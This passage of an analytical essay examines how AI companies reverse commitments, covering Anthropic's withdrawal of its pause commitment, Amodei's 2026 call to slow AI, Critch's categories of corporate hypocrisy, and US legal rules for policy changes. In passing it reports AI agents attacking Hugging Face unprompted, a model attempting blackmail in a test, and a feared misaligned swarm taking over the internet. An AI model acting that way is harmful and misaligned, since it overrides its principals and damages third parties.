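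### Who relied on the commitment

According to aysja, Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that many people relied on, including when choosing careers. People had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the if-then structure. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about reliance, but was surprised by how few "tangible specifics" he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

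The direct reply to him supplied none and only distinguished between a project that changes direction and a company that breaks its safety commitments. Elsewhere, people answered the first half of his question, about who had promised what. Habryka had described his conversations, and Thomas had confirmed the general impression. Thomas also said the policy had played some part in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more.

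Nobody in the exchange named a person who took a job because of the pause commitment and would otherwise have refused it. Such people may exist and prefer to keep quiet, especially if they still work at Anthropic. On Scanlon's view of promises, the company could have wronged the people it deliberately reassured even if they lost nothing. On Thomson's view, somebody must have suffered a loss, and there is little public evidence that anyone did.

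Habryka himself did not rely on the policy. He had said for years that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He complains that employees dismissed his warnings and that other people believed the employees. He described conversations with people who thought it important for American companies to beat China. When he objected that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If he is right, the commitment affected strategy well outside the company. But another commenter, who had often discussed this level of security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue it.

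Habryka also made a larger claim, that about 60 per cent of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone into plans based on conditional commitments and the tests needed to trigger them. METR's staff and others disputed that scale, and Karnofsky said that interest in such tests had come before the commitments. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated some of his figures. He had said that most safety work at Anthropic was organised around the policy, but now attributed perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of that work to it. Even the larger figures would mainly show that people relied on a general idea about regulation, and few of them needed Anthropic in particular to keep its word.

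Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas recalled that staff had wide access to early discussion of something similar that January. In March Anthropic published version 2.1 of the policy, with its "public commitment not to train or deploy". Anyone who joined during that year because of the published text was relying on a commitment that the person responsible for improving the policy was trying to remove. Anthropic did not have to announce every internal proposal, and its board approved the new policy only shortly before publication, but an earlier public warning would have done Anthropic little harm and let these people decide with better information.

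### Whether the escape clause covered the change

Karnofsky wrote that the policy had always contained language warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That description fits version 2 much better than version 1, which mentioned only an extreme emergency. As aysja recalled, Anthropic had written in version 1 that it was not "acceptable for ours to" pose catastrophic risks just because other companies' models did. Someone who accepted a job at Anthropic in early 2024 had therefore read a stronger commitment than someone who accepted one a year later.

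Anthropic used its general power to rewrite the policy rather than the clause in version 2, which described circumstances that had not yet arisen. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to conclude that a rival at or near one of the thresholds was seriously endangering the world. Karnofsky said that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high, and that this was not the reason for the revision.

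Anthropic could have kept the old text and used the clause when the time came. Karnofsky considered this and did not think it obviously wrong. But in the meantime Anthropic would have had two conflicting plans, one for staff to do what was achievable and another for them to do whatever would make the risk very low. He also feared that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

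The escape clause in Section 7.1.7 required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation as conditions of going ahead. Similarly, when METR first proposed escape clauses in 2023, it said that a company using one should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. By rewriting the policy early, Anthropic avoided both of the conditions in Section 7.1.7. It has partly replaced them with a reporting requirement. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, a Risk Report must discuss what the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

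Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. If every company waits for another to move first, none will have strong safeguards, whereas Anthropic would have had them under the old policy.

The clause still matters when judging how much people lost. A careful reader of version 2 could not have counted on Anthropic to pause while a reckless rival overtook it. Version 3.0 did withdraw the assurance that Anthropic would not be the first to cross a dangerous threshold without safeguards.

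### An earlier dispute about the frontier

Some critics recalled a similar case. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, said that in 2022 employees justified working at Anthropic by telling him that it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released some of the most capable models in the world, and people who complained were told that it had never promised not to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had the same impression of Anthropic's commitment. He accepted that Anthropic might not strictly have promised anything, but thought it must have known what people believed and had done nothing to correct them.

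The evidence for this promise is weaker than the evidence for the commitment to pause. Habryka acknowledged that it is mostly private and looks ambiguous from outside, and the employees he spoke to disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise. It would be unfair to treat the episode as a proven breach and then cite it as evidence that Anthropic habitually breaks its word.

The informal remarks about the frontier are still relevant to the later dispute because, by the time employees were defending the scaling policy, they knew that people had taken those remarks as a promise and felt betrayed. If Habryka's account is accurate, some employees even cited the policy's firmness to reassure him about the remarks. Anthropic therefore had good reason to make clear how easily it could change the policy. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the revision than most critics, also say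 that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

### The price of a justified breach

Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He thought abandoning it was right given the company's aims, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz agreed. He was glad that Anthropic had announced the change openly instead of waiting until the policy blocked a new model, and he said that almost nobody wanted it to pause purely because it had once said it would. But he thought that going back on a promise has downsides even when the reasons are strong.

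One consequence for Anthropic is that observers revise their forecasts of how it will behave. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic is the kind of company that keeps difficult promises under competitive pressure or the kind that drops them. If the first kind would withdraw such a commitment 20 per cent of the time and the second kind 80 per cent, the observer should now put the chance that Anthropic is the first kind at 20 per cent. The observer can make this update without being angry or thinking the withdrawal was a mistake. Anthropic can dispute the numbers, but it can't reasonably ask people to learn nothing from the withdrawal.

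The rest of the penalty is meant to deter companies from breaking commitments. Karnofsky had cited the hostility to revisions as a reason to avoid rigid commitments. Mowshowitz answered that this hostility is what enforces a voluntary commitment, because a company keeps one only if breaking it will make people angry. The penalty model supports Mowshowitz, but it also supports Karnofsky's wish for people to look at the reasons for a revision, provided that they can tell good reasons from bad ones often enough.

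Karnofsky and Mowshowitz therefore disagree less than they seem to. People can approve of the new policy and still trust Anthropic's next commitment less. It would be inconsistent, however, to follow Karnofsky's advice to judge every change only on its merits and also expect the company to keep a commitment when it thinks breaking it would be better.

Anthropic's staff soon began to describe parts of version 3.0 as things the company was "committed" to. Mowshowitz concluded that they should say "intending" instead, and he also rejected Thomas's suggestion of "committed to under this policy". The wording matters for the more definite parts of the new policy, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections. If Anthropic wants people to count on these, it will have to explain what makes them harder to withdraw than the commitment to pause.

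Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, but it believed it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, but this would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency instead. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that Anthropic would not follow.

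They were less worried than others about losing the commitment because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they thought that keeping it would have made deploying a dangerous model more embarrassing, and they feared that other companies would now weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. These promises would have been easy to keep, and doing so would have given people some reason to trust the company again.

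Another commenter argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up good safety measures, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, should be saying loudly that a coordinated pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund made a milder version of this complaint about regulation, and Amodei moved some way towards their position in an essay that September.

### Later revisions and the summer pauses

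By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. In that update Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, saying that the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about, and changed a rule about sharing unredacted Risk Reports. Karnofsky had wanted frequent small revisions, and they may well be improvements, but anyone relying on a particular threshold has to keep checking that it is still in place.

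Anthropic has kept to its new timetable so far. It published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 and the next on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit. This is some evidence that it takes the new policy seriously, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a commitment became hard to keep, because publishing a report is much easier than pausing.

A better test came that summer. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. No policy required it to pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down when it sees good reason to. But the pause covered only part of its training and was too short to show whether Anthropic would let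 a rival overtake it.

Mowshowitz had said in advance that if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt its own interests, he would say publicly that he had been wrong to expect it to press ahead almost regardless of risk. A partial halt of several weeks probably doesn't meet that condition, and there is no clear sign that it changed his view or that of any other prominent critic.

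## Companies accused of hypocrisy when they call for caution

In September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. Three days earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national regulation. Both companies kept building the models they wanted restrained. Critics could therefore accuse them of contradicting their past statements and acting against their current ones.

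### Changing a view and acting against it

Suppose that Tarn, the invented laboratory, used to say that governments should not regulate models that design medicines, and now says that nobody should sell one without a licence. If no licensing law exists and Tarn keeps selling its models, its conduct seems to conflict with its new view. New evidence could excuse the change of position but not the unlicensed sales, which look worse as the evidence for licences gets stronger.

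Critics tend to call both Tarn's reversal and its sales hypocrisy because both suggest that the company says whatever suits it. The accusation also lets them avoid arguing about whether licences are a good idea. The sales are likely to do Tarn more harm than the reversal, since Laurent and Clark found that people see more hypocrisy when attitudes conflict with behaviour than when attitudes conflict with each other. Condemning hypocrisy is useful because without it anyone could claim a principle and ignore it without consequences.

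The accusation of hypocrisy can also be mistaken. Wanting a rule for everybody does not oblige Tarn to follow it alone. Suppose Tarn and its only rival each get 3 if both stop selling and 1 if both continue, while a company that sells alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Tarn prefers a law that stops both companies (3) to the present market (1), and prefers the present market to stopping alone (0), so it can sincerely ask for the law while it keeps selling. A company that wanted the law to stop only its rival would be seeking the 4 it gets from selling alone.

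This defence works only if the numbers include the harm to the public. If Tarn's own sales are dangerous enough, it is better for Tarn to stop selling than to carry on, whatever the rival does.

### Critch's case for rewarding some hypocrisy

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to how people attacked AI companies for admitting that their technology could cause human extinction. He thought the attacks lumped together several kinds of conduct, some of which deserved encouragement. His example was a laboratory that might build AGI before any law governs it.

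| Kind | What the laboratory says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No hypocrisy | Nobody should build AGI without regulation | Does not build it |
| Reformative | Nobody should build AGI without regulation | Builds it, makes money and campaigns for regulation |
| Erosive | It shouldn't be allowed, but it is, and regulation is hopeless | Builds it and does nothing for regulation |
| Dishonest (feigned abstinence) | AGI shouldn't be allowed | Builds it in secret |
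| Dishonest (feigned opposition) | AGI should be regulated | Builds it openly and secretly undermines regulation |

Critch doubted that the laboratory in the first row was clearly the best. That laboratory has high integrity, but the reformative one takes resources from the activity it wants to restrain and uses them to restrain it. The reformative laboratory's products also help prove that AGI is powerful enough to need rules. The erosive laboratory may be just as honest, but it weakens the idea that regulation is possible.

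He warned that feigned opposition can pass as reform for a long time. Both laboratories call for regulation in public, but they differ in what they do when legislators start writing a bill. He therefore wanted people to pay close attention to hypocrisy and to reward honesty only when it comes with action for reform.

Several commenters disliked the word "hypocrisy". One pointed out that nobody calls a person a hypocrite for supporting higher taxes without donating to the government. Critch had already granted that reformative hypocrisy arguably needed another name. Another commenter disagreed with his ranking and found sanctimony more loathsome than plain deception.

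The hardest question for Critch came from someone who asked what the reformative laboratory would call for. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, or how to stop others from building it unsafely, it is hard to say what the law should require. A laboratory risks nothing by supporting "regulation" without saying what it should contain. Supporting a specific bill is better evidence of sincerity, because the bill might become law.

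Another commenter applied the idea to Elon Musk, who called for a pause in AI development and then founded an AI company. The commenter came to think it was unfair to mock him for this, since he had lobbied for regulation and supported a California safety bill, but still thought he was doing vast harm. Critch's categories describe only how a company's conduct relates to its words, so a sincere reformer can still make things worse.

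### What OpenAI had said before

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the company's call of 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that AI's growing role in developing AI required "more than voluntary commitments". According to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), the call followed incidents in which some of the company's agents had gone rogue.

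In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) had already urged the United States to set clear national standards, warning that a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety". In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI recommended that the state avoid duplicating or contradicting the requirements of similar democratic governments. By June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that built on the states' safety laws. Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

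OpenAI had treated state laws mainly as an obstacle, but came to treat them as a route to a national standard. In September it endorsed four California bills, which covered independent safety assessments, AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

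He deserves credit for acknowledging the change, but a jump in capabilities does not answer the old objection that state rules would overlap. His better answer, elsewhere in the article, was that Congress had not acted and somebody had to fill the gap. He also still wanted the states to converge on common rules, so OpenAI had kept part of its earlier view.

Suspicion of OpenAI's motives had begun the month before, when the company asked California to tighten the state's main AI safety law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be part of the aim, and the magazine raised the possibility that stricter rules would also keep competitors out. Lehane's proposal would apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems, not to start-ups. That weakens the suspicion that the rules are meant to keep out small rivals, though a new company trying to join the leading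 group would still face the cost of complying.

### What Amodei had said before

Amodei's change was larger. In a 2025 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow development. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple for that to work, and that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

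Amodei's position had begun to change by June. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block the release of a model. Quartz (2026) reported that month that Anthropic still rejected a pause by one company alone, which it thought would only change who led the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

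On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

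He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Amodei said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so there would have been little to do with the extra time. This reasonably explains a change over three years, but his January 2026 statement that slowing down was unworkable is harder to explain, because both of his new reasons concern whether a slowdown is desirable. An attack by an American company's agents is not evidence that China would agree to slow down.

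He had a partial answer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted to stop China from overtaking by restricting its supply of advanced chips and protecting models from theft. But he had long supported chip restrictions, so they can't be what changed his mind. The complaint about overconfidence fits him well here, because "fundamentally untenable" was a very strong description of something he would recommend eight months later.

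### Who objected and who welcomed the change

Amodei's main rivals backed him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

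Altman also took the chance to embarrass Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. He said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it would be "ill-advised" with everything happening in safety. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called this a cheeky dig, since OpenAI had already signalled that it would probably not be ready until the following year.

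Critics had accused Amodei of self-interest before the essay appeared. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, and Amodei replied that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, answered that rich industries often persuade governments to write the rules they want, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported. In September the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

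The bluntest charge of hypocrisy came in November, just after a share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, called the company's hypocrisy "staggering" because it warned of catastrophe while selling powerful models and had loosened its own safety commitments. He argued that restrictions on openly available models would protect Anthropic's business. That gives the company a motive to call for them, but a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. Some of his other evidence is a reason to take Anthropic's warnings seriously, which weakens his case. For example, he cites a test in which one of its models tried to blackmail an engineer.

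Few people argued, as Critch had, that critics should reward the change. The blogger Alberto came closest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he described interpretations of Amodei's proposal ranging from a marketing ploy to a plan far too weak for the danger. He chose to take Amodei's worries at face value because he thought the proposal had flaws even if Amodei was sincere. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the idea that Amodei was protecting his market position, but she was defending his January essay, in which he had said that slowing down was untenable.

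### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a more careful case in October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's list of nine things that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's message. They include $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Another was a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a series of hacks by its model, Claude, was best understood as the result of a faulty test set-up. Calvin noted that Anthropic later walked the letter back, and he criticised the letter rather than the correction.

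Amodei replied that the spending on chips, computing and research was ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and he defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and a leaked draft bill better. He also listed choices that had cost the company money. For example, it had the first of its Mythos models in February but kept them from general release until June while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. It had also refused to sell to companies controlled from China.

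His point about timing is only a partial answer. Nobody can fault a company for not acting in 2025 on a view it adopted in September 2026. But contracts for computing power shape what a company does for years, and one that has changed its mind can slow its spending or explain why it won't. The costly choices are better evidence, though they mostly show that Anthropic will pay for safeguards, not that it will let a rival overtake it.

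Mowshowitz praised Amodei for giving a substantive reply and agreed that the sacrifices were real. He thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

The draft bill matters most for Critch's categories because it shows what Anthropic asked for when it was not addressing the public. By Calvin's account, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill at all. Such a bill might come from a company feigning support for regulation, or from a sincere one that wanted a single national rule and gave away too much to get it. Either company would admit the bill was a mistake once the text had leaked, as Amodei did.

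### What Anthropic did next

In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. He proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His reversal was limited to slowing AI development, as he still thought that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable".

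Anthropic also slowed down a little by itself. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had put off the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. In June, Anthropic had argued against pausing alone, and it went ahead with the delay without a promise from any rival to match it.

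It is hard to judge how much Anthropic is sacrificing with the six-week delay. The delay is much shorter than the four months it held back Mythos, although the company said it might extend it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company's shares rose 8 per cent around the announcement. Shares rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to do serious damage. A company that cared only about its share price might have made the same decision, so the delay is modest evidence of sincerity. The embedded evaluators may provide better evidence in time, because they can see whether the company really moved the staff and computing power.

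### Whether critics would accept the opposite change

One way to test a judgement about Amodei is to reverse the direction of his change of position and keep everything else the same. In this hypothetical case, he calls for a slowdown in January and declares it untenable in September, citing a summer in which models proved easier to control than he had feared. He still leaves part of his January argument unanswered, and his company is still about to sell shares. Anyone who took the real change as an honest update should accept this one too, or name a difference between the two cases other than the conclusion he reached.

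Two reasons might justify judging a reversal toward speed more harshly. The first is that moving too fast could be catastrophic, so such a reversal needs stronger evidence. This is a good reason to be slower to adopt the new policy, although delay also harms people, and Amodei often mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But it has no bearing on whether the imaginary Amodei is sincere. The second is that promising faster progress just before a share sale is an obvious way to please investors, whereas a call to slow down might have lowered the price. It would therefore be fair to be more suspicious of the imaginary Amodei, but only as much as the difference in incentives justifies.

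Wilcox dismisses Anthropic's warnings as science fiction. On that view, the company was right to loosen its safety commitments, yet he holds the loosening against it, along with its requests for tighter rules. Almost nothing Anthropic could have done, short of giving up its business, would have convinced him of its good faith.

Mowshowitz does better, because his judgement of a broken promise did not simply follow his view of the result. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, he accepted that it had strong reasons but still thought it should face consequences for going back on its word. However, he has long wanted more caution, and his criticisms in February and of the draft bill both favoured it. Only his response to a well-argued move towards speed that broke no promise would show whether he would consider it as fairly.

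The people who welcomed Amodei's essay also need to judge changes of position consistently. If a company had abandoned a call for caution after eight months, safety advocates would have asked why it had been so sure. Altman and Musk did not ask Amodei that, and as heads of competing companies they had little reason to.

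## Rules and practices for judging a reversal

Under the change-in-position doctrine, American courts require a government agency that changes its position to admit the change and give good reasons for it. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. Many critics of AI companies demand more than this of those companies.

### What American agencies owe the public

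The leading case concerned swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the ban on indecent broadcasts, used to overlook isolated expletives. It abandoned that policy in 2004 and later found two awards shows indecent because Cher had sworn in one and Nicole Richie in the other. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's reasoning. The court thought an agency that changes a policy must explain why its original reasons are no longer decisive, and why the new rule serves the law at least as well as the old one.

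In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this higher standard. The law requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, and it doesn't distinguish between an agency's first decision and a later one that undoes it. The agency must have good reasons for the new policy and show that it knows it is changing position, so it can't quietly ignore a rule that is still in force. The FCC had openly disowned its earlier rulings, argued that even a single expletive can offend, and imposed no penalty for the two broadcasts.

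Justice Breyer dissented, reading an earlier case as requiring more of an agency that drops an existing policy. But the appeals court's test would have favoured whichever policy came first. If the evidence for two policies is evenly balanced, an agency with no existing policy can choose either. Under that test, it could not later switch without new evidence, even if it had come to think its first choice slightly worse.

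The Court named two situations in which an agency may owe a fuller explanation. Its new policy may rest on findings that contradict the facts behind the old one, or people may have relied heavily on the old policy. The Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Hector Navarro* (2016) concerned the second situation. Since 1978 the Department of Labor had said that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisors, who sell repairs and maintenance. It reversed this position in 2011, although dealers and their staff had negotiated pay around it for decades. The department ignored that reliance and said little more than that it thought its new reading of the law was reasonable.

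The Court held that a regulation with so little explanation could not carry the force of law. It did not decide whether the department had read the law correctly. Justice Ginsburg wrote in a separate opinion that the department might have adequate reasons it had not given.

An agency can't make up for a poor explanation by giving better reasons later. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation. The acting secretary relied on advice that the programme was illegal. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in her explanation, her successor offered several new reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider them. It wanted the public to be able to trust that an agency's reasons are more than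 convenient arguments for a lawsuit.

The acting secretary had also failed to consider how far people had relied on the programme. She had let some of them renew their protection for another two years but had not weighed what the rest would lose. The Supreme Court said that she had to assess their reliance and weigh it against her reasons for ending the programme, but not that she had to accommodate them.

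These rules apply only if the agency has changed its position, which is hard to show if it never took a clear one. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarette products. Some of the companies complained that the agency's guidance had led them to expect an easier test. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the FDA had not changed its position on scientific evidence, because its guidance had been "largely noncommittal". The Court accepted that companies might have understood the guidance differently.

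The FDA did worse on marketing plans, in which companies explain how they will keep their products away from new smokers. It had called these plans "critical" but then declined to evaluate them "for the sake of efficiency". Before the justices, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the error had mattered.

| Situation | What the agency owes |
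|---|---|
| Any change of policy | An acknowledgement that it is changing position, and good reasons |
| New findings contradict the facts behind the old policy | An explanation of why it now sees the facts differently |
| People have relied heavily on the old policy | An assessment of their reliance, weighed against the reasons for change |
| The old statement was vague | Possibly nothing more, because a court may find that no change took place |

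The test in the last row rewards vagueness, because an agency that never says anything definite stays free to change its position. The same is true of companies when their critics apply that test.

### What does not carry over to a company

The doctrine assumes that an agency is free to change its policies, but a company that makes a commitment has given up some of that freedom. Tarn, the hypothetical laboratory, can close a research programme by announcing the decision openly and giving good reasons, but doing the same would not release it from its promise of outside testing. Under the agency standard, the directors would meet their obligations if they considered how the chemist who turned down another job had relied on the promise, then decided that speed mattered more.

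Courts also trust agencies more than outsiders should trust a company. The Supreme Court treated the FCC's deliberate change of course as sufficient evidence that the agency believed in its new policy. A company's deliberate change may show only that the new policy suits it.

In the e-cigarette case, an internal FDA memorandum had called the absence of certain studies a "fatal flaw", a much harder line than the agency had taken in public. A later memorandum, which the FDA withdrew eight days after its date, softened this position. The Supreme Court accepted the agency's assurance that the memoranda had played no part in its decisions, because courts presume good faith unless challengers make a strong showing of bad faith. A journalist with a similar memorandum from Tarn would not have to presume that the directors had acted in good faith.

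The legal bar for reliance is also too high for a young industry. The Supreme Court contrasted the e-cigarette companies' expectations with the decades of reliance in the car dealers' case. Most AI companies have not existed for decades, and a single conversation with a recruiter can change somebody's career. The court's remedy doesn't transfer well either, because a judge can cancel a regulation and make the agency start again, but nobody can go back and test a model before customers used it.

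Two parts of the doctrine suit companies better. Critics can judge a company on the reasons it gave when it acted, and discount the ones it came up with after the complaints began. They can also ask for evidence in proportion to what the company could obtain. The Supreme Court said nobody could expect a controlled study in which researchers deliberately exposed children to swearing, but it distinguished this from data an agency could easily collect. Tarn can easily count what outside testers found in its previous models, but it can't run a trial to learn how many people an untested model would harm.

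### What California and New York require

Two American states have passed laws that make large AI developers explain changes to their safety rules. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, and took effect at the start of 2026.

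According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

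New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will work in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as similar to California's in many respects. The early version required a "safety and security protocol" instead of a framework, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amended version has the same 30-day rule for material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

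Both laws require a developer to follow its published safety plan, but only until the developer changes it. The rule on modifications doesn't require notice before a change takes effect, so a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The rule also sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require the developer to consider who relied on the old text.

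The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material. If Tarn's framework promised four weeks of outside testing, the directors might call a cut to ten days a clarification. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York may therefore eventually settle some of these questions.

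Redactions could hide a change even from careful readers. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who obtained the unredacted text of two versions could therefore compare them for changes hidden from the public. Cybersecurity Law Report quotes a commentator, Agarwal, who expects frameworks to contain more redactions than the companies' transparency reports.

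California can punish some false accounts of a change. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the framework rules cover, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter developers more.

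California is not yet known to have publicly enforced its modification rule, and New York's cannot be enforced before 2027. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing the pause commitment, it published its reasons the same day, but this is poor evidence that the law works. The company had issued a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law, and it regarded its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Any developer can similarly keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the modification rule does not cover.

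### Saying in advance what may change

Organisations can do more than the law requires, for example by labelling each statement as a forecast, a plan or a commitment. Anthropic labels the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as nonbinding, so someone deciding whether to work there can see that the company could miss them without breaking a commitment.

A company can also use labels to get the benefits of a promise without the obligation. Tarn could call its testing rule an intention on its website while its recruiters still call it ironclad. It could also label everything an intention, so that nothing it did would count as a breach. Outsiders can check for this by asking the company which statements it would keep even if doing so seriously hurt it. If it can't name any, it hasn't promised anything, even though its labels are honest.

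The label also has to stay with the statement, or people will remember only the date, as they did with the Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance and AI 2027. An organisation that expects journalists to quote one number should state the uncertainty in the same sentence.

An organisation making a real commitment can state in advance what would release it from that commitment. In August 2013 the Bank of England said that it intended not to raise its main interest rate until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. The stated exceptions were high forecast inflation, rising expectations of inflation and a threat to financial stability, so borrowers knew which kinds of news could end the assurance early. Unemployment reached the threshold much sooner than the Bank had forecast, and the Bank then replaced its guidance without breaking its word.

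One of those exceptions depended on the Bank's own forecast of inflation. An organisation could abuse an escape clause like this by persuading itself that the condition holds. This is harder when outsiders can observe the condition, as they can with an official statistic.

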